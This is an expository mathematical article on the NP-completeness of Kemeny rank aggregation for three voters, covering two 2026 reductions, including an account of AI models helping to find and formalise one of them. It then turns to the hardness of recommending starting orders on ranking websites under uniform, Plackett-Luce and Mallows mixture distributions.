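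Suppose the ranking reverses D → A, which is then its one reversed arrow in the top cycle of each column. The top right cycle also contains C → D, so the ranking cannot reverse that arrow and must reverse F → C in the bottom left cycle. The bottom right cycle contains both F → C and C → E, so the ranking cannot reverse C → E and must reverse E → B in the middle left cycle. The three reversed arrows are the only ones that go against alphabetical order, and the ranking is ABCDEF.

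Suppose instead that it does not reverse D → A. Then it must reverse B → D in the top left cycle and C → D in the top right one. The middle right cycle already contains B → D, so E → B is ruled out and the third reversed arrow is C → E. This gives DAEBFC. (A computer can also confirm the result by trying all 720 orders.)

The full construction has one gadget for each vertex, and every letter stands for a *block* of M alternatives instead of one, where M is a large number that we choose later. The order ABCDEF puts the vertex on the left side of the cut, and DAEBFC puts it on the right. Reversing the majority between two blocks now reverses M² arrows, so each gadget adds at least 3M² reversed arrows, and exactly 3M² only in these two orders.

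### Two extra alternatives for each edge

The gadgets are numbered 1 to n, like the vertices, and everything in a lower-numbered gadget beats everything in a higher-numbered one. For an edge between vertices i and j, with i < j, let q = (i + j)/2, which is a whole number because j − i is even. The edge has two alternatives of its own, ℓ and r. The following table lists the blocks that beat each of them, and each beats all the other blocks.

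| Gadget | Blocks that beat ℓ | Blocks that beat r |
|---|---|---|
| before i | all | all |
| i | A | A, B, E, F |
| between i and q | none | none |
| q | B, D, F | B, D, F |
| between q and j | all | all |
| j | A, B, C, D, E | C, D |
| after j | none | none |

Suppose the gadgets are in order and we move ℓ down the ranking from the top. The number of reversed arrows falls by M when ℓ passes a block that beats it and rises by M when ℓ passes a block that it beats. So the number falls until ℓ reaches gadget i, rises until around the midpoint, falls again until gadget j, and rises after that. There are two low points, one at each end of the edge.

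The low points are equally deep, apart from effects inside gadgets i and j. If ℓ is in gadget i, it is above 3 blocks of gadget q that beat it, above all 6 blocks of every gadget between q and j, and above 5 blocks of gadget j. There are (j − i)/2 − 1 gadgets between q and j, so the number of reversed arrows is (3(j − i) + 2)M. If ℓ is in gadget j, the same calculation with the gadgets on the other side of q gives the same number. For r, the number is (3(j − i) − 1)M in either gadget.

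The midpoint is never the best place. Because i and j are at least 6 apart, at least two full gadgets lie between i and q, and ℓ and r beat all 12 of those gadgets' blocks. Moving from just after gadget i to gadget q therefore adds at least 12M, and the position within gadget q can reduce this by at most 6M.

The rest depends on the order of the blocks inside gadgets i and j. In gadget i, only A beats ℓ. If the order is ABCDEF, we can put ℓ directly after A without reversing any of its arrows to or from this gadget. If the order is DAEBFC, D comes before A, so ℓ is on the wrong side of at least one of them, which adds M. In gadget j, ℓ beats only F, and again ABCDEF adds nothing and DAEBFC adds M. We can put ℓ at either end of the edge, so ℓ adds nothing as long as at least one end is on the left.

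The reverse is true for r. The order ABCDEF adds at least 2M in either gadget, while DAEBFC adds only M. In gadget i, for example, r can go between F and C, where it is on the wrong side of only D. This gives four cases.

| Side of i | Side of j | Added by ℓ | Added by r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0 | 2M | 2M |
| left | right | 0 | M | M |
| right | left | 0 | M | M |
| right | right | M | M | 2M |

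A cut edge therefore reduces the number of reversed arrows by exactly M. Its two alternatives and the fixed part together account for (6(j − i) + 2)M reversed arrows, compared with (6(j − i) + 3)M for any other edge.

### Why the blocks are so large

Peters sets M = 1000(n + 1)⁴. Reversing one more majority between two blocks adds a penalty of M², which is more than rearranging the edge alternatives could remove. A Kemeny ranking therefore has the gadgets in order, with every gadget in one of its two best orders. Putting an edge alternative on the wrong side of one more block adds a penalty of M. The table leaves open the arrows between edge alternatives, but there are at most n⁴ of them and their combined penalty is less than M, so they cannot give a smaller cut a lower total penalty than a larger one.

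This argument assumes that the members of each block stay together, but a ranking could scatter them. Conitzer proved that scattering never helps. All members of a block have the same majorities against any alternative outside it. Suppose some outside alternatives separate two pieces of a block. If at least half of these alternatives beat the block, we move the upper piece down to join the lower one. Otherwise, we move the lower piece up. Neither move increases the number of reversed arrows, so we can repeat this until every block is in one piece.

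If c is the largest possible number of cut edges, the smallest number of reversed arrows is

**3nM² + (sum of (6(j − i) + 3)M over all edges) − cM + (at most n⁴).**

The last term is smaller than M, so the formula gives a different range for each value of c. Deciding whether c is at least k therefore amounts to deciding whether some ranking reverses at most a certain number of arrows.

For the triangle, with vertices 6, 12 and 18, the gadgets contribute 54M². The edges span distances of 6, 6 and 12, so they contribute 39M + 39M + 75M = 153M if all three vertices are on the same side. With 6 and 12 on the left and 18 on the right, two edges are cut, and the edges' contribution falls to 151M. The six edge alternatives form 15 pairs, which can add at most 15 more.

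With n = 18, M is 130,321,000, and the three voters rank about 14 billion alternatives. The translation still counts as fast because the number of alternatives grows only like the fifth power of n. As in the four-voter proof, the differences that matter are tiny, since one cut edge more or less changes the total distance of about 10²⁰ by roughly one part in a trillion.

### How three voters produce the tournament

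We now need three rankings whose majorities are the ones described above. Without the edge alternatives, they are as follows.

- **Voter 1** lists the gadgets from 1 to n, each in the order AEFBCD.
- **Voter 2** lists the gadgets from n down to 1, each in the order BDFACE.
- **Voter 3** lists the gadgets from 1 to n, each in the order CDEABF, and reverses the order of the M alternatives inside every block.

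Voters 1 and 3 outvote voter 2 on the order of the gadgets. Inside each block, voters 1 and 2 use the same order and outvote voter 3. Between the six blocks of a gadget, the majorities match those in the six-alternative example.

For an edge between i and j, each voter inserts ℓ and r in a different gadget.

- Voter 1 inserts them in gadget i: A ℓ E F B r C D.
- Voter 2 inserts them in gadget q: B D F ℓ r A C E.
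- Voter 3 inserts them in gadget j: C D r E A B ℓ F.

Voter 1 has the deciding vote in gadget i because the other two votes cancel. Voter 2 ranks the gadgets in reverse order and places ℓ and r above all of gadget i, while voter 3 places them below it. Voter 1 places only A above ℓ, and A, E, F and B above r, which matches the table of majorities. In the same way, voter 2 has the deciding vote in gadget q and voter 3 in gadget j.

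In all other gadgets, two voters agree on where to put ℓ and r. Voters 1 and 3 put everything before gadget i above ℓ and r, and everything after gadget j below them. Voters 1 and 2 put ℓ and r above everything between i and q, and voters 2 and 3 put them below everything between q and j.

The count also requires that the three voters never all agree on the order of two edge alternatives, since that would make the margin 3. If the two alternatives belong to the same edge, voter 1 ranks ℓ above r and voter 3 ranks r above ℓ. If they belong to different edges and voters 1 and 3 both rank the first edge's alternative higher, then neither end of the first edge has a higher number than the corresponding end of the second, and at least one has a lower number. The first edge's midpoint therefore also has a lower number, so voter 2, who goes through the gadgets in reverse order, ranks the first edge's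 alternatives below the second's.

So the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair in the profile. The translation is fast and preserves the answer, which proves that Kemeny's decision problem is NP-complete for three voters.

### How the proof came about

OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction. ("Ultra" is a mode in Codex that encourages the model to divide its work among many subagents.) Peters had been asking language models for some time to prove hardness for five voters, with little success. He gave this model Conitzer's paper and the paper with the seven-voter proof in the prompt. He also warned it against trying to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, because earlier models had kept trying this and he considered it a dead end.

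The model worked on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes and produced a complicated reduction for five voters, with 26 alternatives in each vertex gadget and additional "wall" gadgets to keep the ranking in order. Peters had GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify it in many passes. He then asked Claude Fable 5 to work towards three voters. It made little progress but left notes and scripts, which he gave to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra along with the five-voter reduction. After roughly four more hours, that model reported, "I think we may have the n=3 result," and it was right.

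Peters then looked for the simplest possible version in a long back-and-forth. He says he made his main mathematical contributions at this stage. For example, he suggested the rule about edges with even differences of at least 6, which allowed a smaller gadget and fewer case distinctions. The six-block gadget came from a search with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Peters wrote the paper himself because he found current models "really very bad at explaining their thinking to humans".

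He then used Claude models to help formalise the reduction's correctness in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by its logical rules. He has also begun a Lean library of other hardness reductions.

### A second proof, with one alternative per edge

Madarasi independently proved the same result, and his manuscript was essentially complete when Peters's preprint appeared in the same month. He used ChatGPT to search the literature, edit the text and check proofs informally. His main theorem is that Kemeny's decision problem is NP-complete for exactly three voters, even when the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair of candidates.

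Peters's profiles also have this property, but Madarasi states it as part of the theorem and builds further results on it, including an exact threshold for how much agreement makes the problem easy. When the property holds, all majorities are equally strong, so the only difficulty is deciding which of them to reverse.

His reduction also starts from Max Cut, but on graphs in which every vertex has exactly four edges. Let X be the set of vertices on one side. If we count four edges for each vertex in X, we count every cut edge once and every edge inside X twice. Therefore

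**cut edges = 4 · (vertices in X) − 2 · (edges inside X).**

A reduction then only has to reward each vertex in X and penalise each edge inside X. For every vertex, Madarasi uses a gadget with six blocks of alternatives, which the voters rank 123456, 632541 and 452163. Only two orders, 234516 and 245163, go against the majority on as few as two pairs of blocks. The second order means that the vertex is in X. Block 1 has M + 2 alternatives and the other five have M, so the second order goes against the majority on 2M fewer pairs of alternatives than the first.

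Each edge has one extra alternative, whose penalty is M higher, give or take 2, when both ends of the edge are in X than when at most one is. In total, the reward for the vertices minus the penalty for the edges is M/2 for each cut edge. M is large enough that the small deviations and the arrows between edge alternatives together contribute less than M/2.

Madarasi's profiles are much smaller than Peters's. For the complete graph on five vertices, Madarasi's three voters rank 61,460 alternatives, and Peters's rank about 166 billion. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, because both numbers grow only polynomially in the number of vertices. Peters also chose a larger M than he needed.

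### Every number of voters from three up

Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with one or two voters, and the decision version is now known to be NP-complete for every fixed number of voters from three up. The 2001 proof covers the even numbers from four up. The odd numbers from seven up had been settled by the time of Peters's 2016 poster. The July 2026 proofs cover three voters directly and extend the result to five by adding two voters with opposite rankings.

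Several other hardness proofs start from the four-voter problem, and Peters lists some results that now hold for fewer voters. One is for the Egalitarian Kemeny rule, which minimises the distance to the worst-off voter. The argument with four copies of the alternatives also works with three copies and three voters, so this rule is NP-hard to compute for three voters instead of four. Madarasi also proves this, even when the three rankings are all equally far from each other.

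The three-voter result also strengthens a result about *single-peaked* profiles, in which the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Gábor Erdélyi, Martin Lackner and Andreas Pfandler showed that, with eight voters, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives in the voters' rankings can make a profile single-peaked. Their proof starts from the NP-hardness of Kemeny with four voters. Starting from three voters instead shows that the problem is already NP-hard with six.

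Some researchers had already linked other problems to the open three-voter case. In *On weakly and strongly popular rankings*, Kraiczy, Cseh and Manlove (2021) studied rankings that no majority of voters would want to replace with another, if each voter prefers whichever ranking is closer to their own. With two or three voters, a computer can quickly check whether a given ranking has this property. Kraiczy and colleagues proved that with four or five voters, a fast method for finding a ranking that a majority prefers to a given one would also solve Kemeny's problem for three voters. Because that problem is now known to be NP-hard, no such method can exist unless P = NP.

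## A voting site that suggests a starting order: the uniform distribution

The previous sections dealt with rankings that voters had already completed, but a similar problem comes up before a user has ranked anything. Many voting websites show the alternatives in an arbitrary order, and each user drags them into the order she prefers. The closer the starting order is to the one she wants, the less she has to do. *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (Li, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) studies which starting order a site should suggest to save her the most time.

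If the site knew her ranking, it could show it to her, and she would only have to check it. Usually the site has only past data, from which it can estimate how likely each ranking is. So it must choose one starting order that works well on average when her ranking is drawn at random from a probability distribution.

### How a user sorts a list

The time depends on how people drag the alternatives. Li and colleagues consider two familiar sorting methods. In *selection sort*, the user finds her favourite alternative and drags it to the top, then drags her second favourite to second place, and so on. In *insertion sort*, she works down the list and drags each alternative up to its proper place among those above it, which she has already sorted. She may switch between the two methods at any step.

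Suppose the site suggests dcab and the user wants abcd. With insertion sort, she leaves d where it is, drags c up one position (cdab), drags a up two (acdb) and drags b up two (abcd). These three moves cover 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 positions. With selection sort, she drags a up two positions (adcb), b up two (abdc) and c up one (abcd). She again makes two moves of two positions and one move of one position, but in a different order.

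This happens because, with either method, the user drags each alternative at most once, past exactly those alternatives that start above it but belong below it. The length of its move therefore depends only on the starting order and the target. Li and colleagues prove that every mixture of the two methods leads to the same number of moves of each length.

Their *time function* gives each move a time that depends on its length and includes the time the user spends deciding what to move, then adds up these times. In the simplest case, the time is proportional to the length, so a move of four positions takes four times as long as a move of one. The total time is then proportional to the total number of positions moved. Each position moved puts one pair of alternatives into the right order, and no pair ever changes back. If moving one position takes one unit of time, **the time from a starting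 order to a target equals the Kendall tau distance between them**. For example, dcab and abcd disagree on every pair except a and b, so their distance is 5.

### The recommendation problem

The inputs to the *recommendation problem* are a probability distribution over rankings, a time function and a number δ. The question is whether some starting order has an expected time of at most δ. When time is proportional to the length of a move, the question becomes whether some ranking has an expected Kendall tau distance of at most δ to a random draw from the distribution.

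The simplest distribution with more than one possible target is the *uniform distribution* over n different rankings, which gives each of them probability 1/n. A site might use it if it believes that a user has one of n typical rankings but has no idea which. The expected distance from a starting order is then

**(distance to ranking 1 + distance to ranking 2 + … + distance to ranking n) / n,**

which is the total distance in Kemeny's problem divided by n.

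This gives a reduction from Kemeny's problem. Given n rankings and a number d, we make each ranking equally likely and set δ = d/n. Some starting order has an expected time of at most δ exactly when some ranking has a total distance of at most d to the given rankings. For the three rankings abc, bca and cab, a threshold of 4 in Kemeny's problem becomes 4/3 here.

Li and colleagues used the result of Dwork and colleagues to conclude that the recommendation problem is NP-complete for a uniform distribution over four rankings. With the July 2026 proofs by Peters and Madarasi, the same reduction shows that it is NP-complete for three. The three rankings in those proofs are always different, because two identical rankings would form a majority on every pair and there would be no majority cycles. With two equally likely rankings, the problem is easy because the site can suggest either one.

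As with short ballots, the hardness doesn't matter for a list of ten alternatives, and few people would sort a thousand by hand.

### How workers sorted numbers

Li and colleagues tested their model of dragging on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers dragged random whole numbers between 0 and 100 into increasing order. Each worker sorted 20 lists of ten numbers in the first experiment and 30 lists of five in the second. The analysis covers 492 workers and 9,840 lists from the first experiment, and 344 workers and 10,320 lists from the second.

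| Average per list | Ten numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting time | 24.4 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Moves | 7.69 | 2.91 |
| Moves that match selection or insertion sort | 5.09 (66%) | 2.21 (76%) |
| Positions covered | 22.59 | 5.05 |

A quarter to a third of the moves did not produce exactly the list that one step of selection or insertion sort would have produced. But the workers wasted almost no movement. On average, a random list of ten numbers has 22.5 pairs in the wrong order, and the workers moved numbers a total of 22.59 positions. With five numbers, they moved them 5.05 positions, while the average distance between the starting and final orders was 5.04.

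The number of positions a user drags alternatives across equals the Kendall tau distance as long as she never drags an alternative past one that is already on the correct side of it. This holds whether she drags alternatives up or down, and in any sequence. So the workers' departures from the two sorting methods matter little for the theorem. The assumption that time is proportional to distance is more doubtful.

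To test it, Li and colleagues predicted each worker's sorting times from the distance alone, from the number of moves alone, and from both. They then counted how often each prediction had the smallest error on lists they had held back.

| Best prediction | Ten numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 217 workers | 138 workers |
| Number of moves only | 199 workers | 180 workers |
| Both | 76 workers | 26 workers |

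Distance alone best predicted sorting time for 44 percent of workers with ten numbers and 40 percent with five. For the others, the number of moves mattered. The exact split is uncertain because each worker sorted only 20 or 30 lists, and lists that need more moves also tend to need longer moves. Even the best prediction for each worker had a typical error of 6.6 seconds for ten numbers (27 percent of the average sorting time) and 2.8 seconds for five (36 percent). The results leave out workers who made too many mistakes, didn't finish, or had the most variable times, so the errors for all users would probably be larger.

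### When every move has a fixed cost

It seems natural that a move should take some time however short it is, since the user has to find the alternative, grab it and let go. Suppose each move takes s seconds plus p seconds for every position it covers. The total time is then

**p · (Kendall tau distance) + s · (number of moves).**

Setting s to about 1.9 seconds per move and p to about 0.4 seconds per position reproduces both average sorting times in the experiments. This estimate is crude, because it combines two groups of workers and ignores the time they needed to read the list. Still, it suggests that the fixed time per move is too large to neglect.

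A fixed cost for each *list* would not affect the choice of starting order, since it would be the same for every order. But the number of moves depends on the starting order, even among orders with the same total distance. Suppose abc and bca are equally likely targets. We saw in the first section that abc, bac and bca all have a total distance of 2 to these two rankings. The table shows the total number of moves from each of these orders to the two targets.

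| Starting order | Total distance | Moves, dragging only upwards | Moves, dragging either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| bac | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| bca | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In both of the model's sorting methods, the user only drags items upwards. To get from abc to bca, she makes two moves, dragging b past a and then c past a. To get from bca to abc, she makes one move, dragging a up two positions. If she could also drag items downwards, she could get from abc to bca in one move, but starting from bac would still take her more moves than starting from either of the other two orders.

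For times proportional to distance, Li and colleagues give a fast approximation method that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest expected time. They remark that it also applies when each move adds a fixed amount of time. That doesn't follow, because the method only makes the distance small. In the example, it could return abc, with a total time of 2p + 2s, although bca takes only 2p + s.

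The gap can be larger with longer lists. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and the user is equally likely to want one particular alternative at the top or at the bottom, with the other nine in a fixed order. Measured by distance, either of these two rankings is a best starting order. If the alternative starts at the bottom but belongs at the top, the user can drag it up nine positions in one move. If it starts at the top but belongs at the bottom, a user who only drags upwards has to move each of the other nine past it. At 1.9 seconds per move plus 0.4 per position, the first case takes 5.5 seconds and the second takes 20.7.

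Even without ties, the Kemeny ranking can be the slower suggestion. For the targets abcde, bcdea and abced, the majorities contain no cycle and abcde is the only Kemeny ranking. In total over the three targets, a user starting from abcde covers 5 positions in 5 moves, while one starting from bcdea covers 9 positions in 3 moves. The suggestion bcdea is faster whenever s is more than twice p. With the same rough estimates, reaching the target takes 3.1 seconds on average from bcdea and 3.8 from abcde.

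A starting order with the smallest expected distance is still guaranteed to take at most 1 + s/p times as long as the fastest one. This is because every move covers at least one position, so the number of moves is never larger than the distance, and the total time is between p and p + s times the distance. The paper's more general theorem about times that are close to proportional gives the same factor. With the rough estimates above, the factor is between five and six, so this guarantee is much weaker than "any chosen percentage". Some other method might do better, since these examples only rule out the argument in the remark.

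### Hardness survives the fixed cost

The paper's hardness theorem also assumes that time is proportional to distance. We can remove this assumption here by making the lists so long that the distance outweighs the number of moves.

Suppose we have three rankings of m alternatives, and let K be the smallest total Kendall tau distance from any single ranking to these three. We replace each alternative with a block of N copies, in the same order in all three rankings. If we order the blocks by a Kemeny ranking of the original alternatives, the total distance is N²K, because each disagreement between two alternatives becomes N² disagreements between their copies.

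No other order has a smaller total distance, because scattering the copies never reduces it. Conitzer's argument from the previous section still works if we add up margins instead of counting arrows.

The number of moves grows much more slowly. There are mN copies, and the user drags each at most once for each of the three targets, so the moves add at most 3mNs seconds. One more disagreement in the original problem adds pN² seconds. If N is larger than 3ms/p, this is more than all the moves can add, so we can still tell K disagreements from K + 1 by the total time.

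So for any fixed s and any fixed p > 0, a fast method for three equally likely targets would also solve Kemeny's problem for three voters. The recommendation problem is still NP-hard when every move has a fixed penalty.

The argument breaks down if p is zero and only the number of moves matters. Li and colleagues suggested studying a closely related measure, the *Ulam distance*, which is the smallest number of moves needed to turn one ranking into another when the user may drag alternatives any distance in either direction. Whether minimising the total Ulam distance is NP-hard was an open question until Fischer, Goldenberg and colleagues (2025) proved that it is, in *Hardness of Median and Center in the Ulam Metric*. Their proof did not limit the number of rankings. A fast exact method already existed for three rankings, and Habib (2026) proved in *Ulam Median is NP-hard for Four Permutations*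 that the problem is NP-hard for four.

The threshold is therefore one ranking higher than for the Kendall tau distance, but beyond it the problem is harder to approximate. *Hardness of Approximation of Rank Aggregation on Ulam Metric* (Azgor, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method for four rankings can guarantee a total within any factor below 1.02 of the minimum. These results apply to a user who always finds the fewest possible moves, so they don't directly cover selection and insertion sort, which can need more, as they do from abc to bca.

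### Does a good suggestion save time?

In another Mechanical Turk study, Li and colleagues tested whether better starting orders make sorting faster. They fixed a correct order of ten numbers and had each worker sort two series of ten lists. In the first series, which they call the random strategy, they added random noise to the numbers and started each list in the resulting order. In the second, they ordered the same numbers by the *Borda rule*, which counts how many others each alternative is placed above in the rankings from earlier rounds and ranks the alternatives by their totals.

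The Borda suggestions reduced the average sorting time by up to 50 percent. Practice doesn't seem to explain this, because the times in the first series stayed almost constant from the first list to the last. Li and colleagues don't report how many workers took part.

The "random" orders were also already fairly good. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 or 20. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, that puts about 5 or 8 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, respectively, compared with about half of them for a random shuffle. A site that currently shows its alternatives in an arbitrary order might therefore gain more than this comparison suggests.

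But the correct order never changed, so the best suggestion was that order. The study shows that starting close to the target helps. It doesn't test how much time a site can save when it has to compromise between several possible targets, which is when the recommendation problem becomes hard.

### Numbers are not preferences

Sorting numbers also has one right answer, and people can tell immediately that 30 is less than 40. Someone ranking candidates or meeting times may spend much longer deciding on an order than dragging the items into place, and a better starting order doesn't necessarily make the decision faster.

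An experiment at the US Census Bureau gives some idea of what happens when a ranking has no right answer. In *Drag-and-Drop Versus Numeric Entry Options*, Genter, García Trejo and Nichols (2022) asked 1,293 employees to rank six tasks by how much time they spent on them. About half dragged the tasks into order, and the others typed a number next to each task, which didn't reorder the list. The two groups took about the same time. We would expect this if most of the time went into reading and deciding, although the experiment didn't measure that separately.

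Genter and colleagues also found that an unchanged list is hard to interpret. Of the 646 people in the drag-and-drop group, 34 left the tasks in their starting order. The survey software recorded a ranking for 17 of them and a missing answer for the other 17, apparently depending on whether they had begun to drag something. The starting orders were random, and six tasks have 720 possible orders, so we would expect only about one person to start with the order she wanted. Most of the 34 had probably skipped the question or didn't care enough to change anything.

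This matters more when a site's suggestions are good, because many users should then have no reason to change the list. It is hard to tell whether those users agree with the suggestion or have ignored the question. In the framework of Li and colleagues, the site also adds each final ranking to the data from which it makes later suggestions. If it counts ignored lists as agreement, the data will increasingly favor its own suggestion.

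Undecided users pose a similar problem, because someone who has no firm view on a and b may prefer whichever the site puts first. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their framework for people who have already formed their preferences, such as those who know when they are free for a meeting.

It is unclear how strong the effect would be. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, randomised the order of the candidates in survey experiments on three American elections in 2022. He estimated 264 effects of ballot position on how well candidates did, and 240 were not statistically significant. But with samples of 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska, the experiments could easily have missed small effects.

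He did find that many people filled in the ballot according to its layout. The ballots were grids with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank, and people commonly marked a straight diagonal, which ranks the candidates in the order listed. In the two Alaskan elections, 31 and 37 percent of respondents marked the same pattern on two versions of the question, although at most 3 percent saw the candidates in the same order both times.

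Leaving a drag-and-drop list in its starting order is the equivalent of the diagonal. If the starting orders are random, such responses are spread evenly over all rankings and favour no alternative on average. If the site suggests the same order to everyone, every such response counts as support for that order.

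## Mixtures of ranking models: several groups, each with its own typical ranking

Under the uniform distribution over n rankings, every user wants exactly one of n orders. A more realistic assumption is that users fall into a few groups whose members have similar but not identical tastes. Statisticians describe such a group with a *ranking model*, a probability distribution over all m! rankings that depends on only a few numbers. Li and colleagues study the recommendation problem for two standard ranking models, Plackett-Luce and Mallows, and for mixtures of them.

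### Two models of a single group

The *Plackett-Luce model*, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, gives each alternative a positive weight and builds a ranking from the top down. It picks the first alternative with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second in the same way from those that remain, and so on. If w₁ is the weight of the alternative in first place, w₂ the weight of the one in second place and so on, the probability of the ranking is

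**w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) · w₂/(w₂ + … + wₘ) · w₃/(w₃ + … + wₘ) · …**

For example, if a, b and c have weights 4, 2 and 1, the ranking abc has probability 4/7 · 2/3 = 8/21.

The probability that a ranks above b is w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)), which depends only on their two weights. This is the probability that the model picks a when it first picks one of the two. Picks of other alternatives don't affect the order of a and b.

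The *Mallows model*, which Colin Mallows published in 1957, has a *central ranking* and a noise parameter φ (phi) greater than 0 and at most 1. The probability of a ranking at Kendall tau distance d from the central one is φᵈ/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional disagreement with the central ranking therefore multiplies the probability by φ. If φ is close to 0, nearly every draw is the central ranking, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

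The table compares the Plackett-Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1 to the Mallows model with central ranking abc and φ = 1/2.

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| acb | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| bac | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| bca | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| cab | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| cba | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In the Mallows model, the probability that a is above b depends on φ and on how far apart they are in the central ranking. If a is g places above b there, the probability is

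**(1 + 2φ + 3φ² + … + gφ^(g−1)) / ((1 + φ + … + φ^(g−1)) · (1 + φ + … + φ^g)).**

For neighbours this is 1/(1 + φ), which is 2/3 in the example. For a and c, which are two places apart, it is 16/21, or about 0.762. If a is g places *below* b, the probability is 1 minus this fraction. (The full version of Li and colleagues' paper prints the fraction itself in that case, which must be a slip.)

### Only the pairwise probabilities matter

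The recommendation problem asks for the ranking with the smallest expected Kendall tau distance to a random draw. That distance is a sum over pairs, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. If a proposed ranking puts a above b, this pair adds 1 to the distance when the draw puts b above a, and 0 otherwise. So

**expected distance = sum of P(b above a) over all pairs in which the proposed ranking puts a above b.**

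Two distributions with the same pairwise probabilities therefore have the same best rankings, even if they differ in other ways. To find the best rankings of ten alternatives, we need only 45 pairwise probabilities instead of one probability for each of the 3,628,800 rankings.

The margin identity from the first section also holds here. The majority graph now has an arrow from a to b if P(a above b) is more than 1/2, and the arrow's margin is P(a above b) − P(b above a). The expected distance of a ranking is the sum, over all pairs, of the smaller of P(a above b) and P(b above a), plus the total margin of the arrows that the ranking reverses.

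Small errors in the probabilities also have a limited effect. A lemma in *Ranking Median Regression* (Clémençon, Korba and Sibony, 2017) implies that, with m alternatives, if each estimated pairwise probability is off by at most ε, the best ranking for the estimates has an expected distance at most m(m − 1)ε above the true minimum. For ten alternatives and errors of at most one percentage point, the excess is at most 0.9.

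### One group is easy

For a single Plackett-Luce model, sorting the alternatives by weight gives a best ranking. P(a above b) is at least 1/2 exactly when a has at least as much weight as b, so the sorted ranking reverses no arrow of the majority graph.

For a single Mallows model, the central ranking is best. Li and colleagues read this off the formula for the pairwise probabilities, but we can also prove it by exchanging two alternatives. Suppose that the central ranking puts a above b. Take any ranking that has b above a and exchange the two, leaving everything else in place. This corrects the order of a and b. Now consider an alternative c that lies between them in the ranking. If c also lies between them in the central ranking, the exchange corrects two more pairs. Otherwise it corrects one pair and spoils one. The new ranking is therefore closer to the central one by at least 1, which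 makes it at least 1/φ times as likely. Since the exchange matches every ranking that has b above a with a different one that has a above b, P(a above b) is at least 1/φ times P(b above a). It follows that

**P(b above a) ≤ φ/(1 + φ),**

which is at most 1/2. The central ranking reverses no arrow, so it is a best ranking.

Both models satisfy *stochastic transitivity*, meaning that if a is above b and b is above c, each with probability at least 1/2, then a is above c with probability at least 1/2. Clémençon and colleagues note that when this holds and no pair is tied, the best ranking is unique, and each alternative's place is one plus the number of alternatives that beat it.

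### Mixtures

A *mixture* has k *components*, each with its own model and its own share of the population. To draw a ranking, we pick a component with probability equal to its share, then draw from that component's model. The probability that a is above b in the mixture is the average of the components' probabilities, weighted by their shares.

Each component is stochastically transitive, but an average of them may not be, just as voters who each have a coherent ranking can together produce a Condorcet cycle. This is why the recommendation problem is hard for mixtures.

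Finding the groups in a set of observed rankings is a separate problem that has fast methods. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) credits Awasthi and colleagues with the first fast method for mixtures of two Mallows models, and Liu and Moitra with one for any fixed number of components. Liu and Moitra's method recovers the central rankings exactly with high probability. With three groups, a site could learn each group's typical ranking and still have no fast way to find the best starting order for someone whose group it doesn't know, as we will now see.

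### From four voters to four components

Li and colleagues reduce Kemeny's problem for four voters to the recommendation problem for a mixture with four components, each with a share of 1/4. They turn each voter into a group whose members nearly all agree with that voter.

In the Plackett-Luce version, the component for a voter gives weight m^(4(m − r)) to the alternative in that voter's place r. The last alternative therefore has weight 1, and every other alternative has m⁴ times the weight of the one just below it. The paper's definition requires weights that add up to 1, so we divide each weight by their sum, which changes no probability. A draw reverses any given pair of neighbours in the voter's ranking with probability 1/(m⁴ + 1), and any other pair with a smaller probability. With ten alternatives, a draw matches the voter's ranking exactly at least 99.5 percent of the time.

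The weights are enormous, but the reduction only requires writing them down. With a thousand alternatives, the largest weight has about 12,000 digits, which a computer can handle easily. The number of digits grows only slightly faster than the number of alternatives, m.

Now take any proposed ranking, and let D be its total distance to the four voters. If every draw were exactly the voter's ranking, the expected distance would be D/4. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs changes this by at most 1/(m⁴ + 1), so the expected distance differs from D/4 by at most

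m(m − 1) / (2(m⁴ + 1)),

which is less than 1/8 for every m.

Kemeny's decision problem asks whether some ranking has D at most d. Since D is a whole number, it is either at most d or at least d + 1, and D/4 is either at most d/4 or at least d/4 + 1/4. The error is less than half of this gap, so we can put the threshold in the middle:

**Some ranking has a total distance of at most d exactly when some ranking has an expected distance of at most (d + 1/2)/4.**

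The expected distance of any proposed ranking is quick to compute from the formulas above, so the problem is in NP. It is therefore NP-complete for four Plackett-Luce components.

### Two corrections to the published proof

The proof in the full version of Li and colleagues' paper omits a factor of 1/4 when it adds up the four components, so it uses the threshold d + 1/2 instead of (d + 1/2)/4. This makes the reduction give wrong answers. For example, the four voters we constructed from a triangle in the section on four voters have a smallest total distance of 26, so the smallest expected distance in the mixture is about 6.5. No ranking has a total distance of at most 10, so the correct answer for d = 10 is no. But the uncorrected reduction gives the answer yes, because 6.5 is below its threshold of 10.5. The corrected threshold is 2.625, which gives the correct answer.

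The second problem is that the Mallows version of the proof sets φ to 0, although the paper defines the model only for φ greater than 0. The proof uses the voters' rankings as the central rankings of four components, and setting φ to 0 makes every draw a central ranking. The mixture is then just the uniform distribution over those four rankings, so the proof establishes nothing new about Mallows models.

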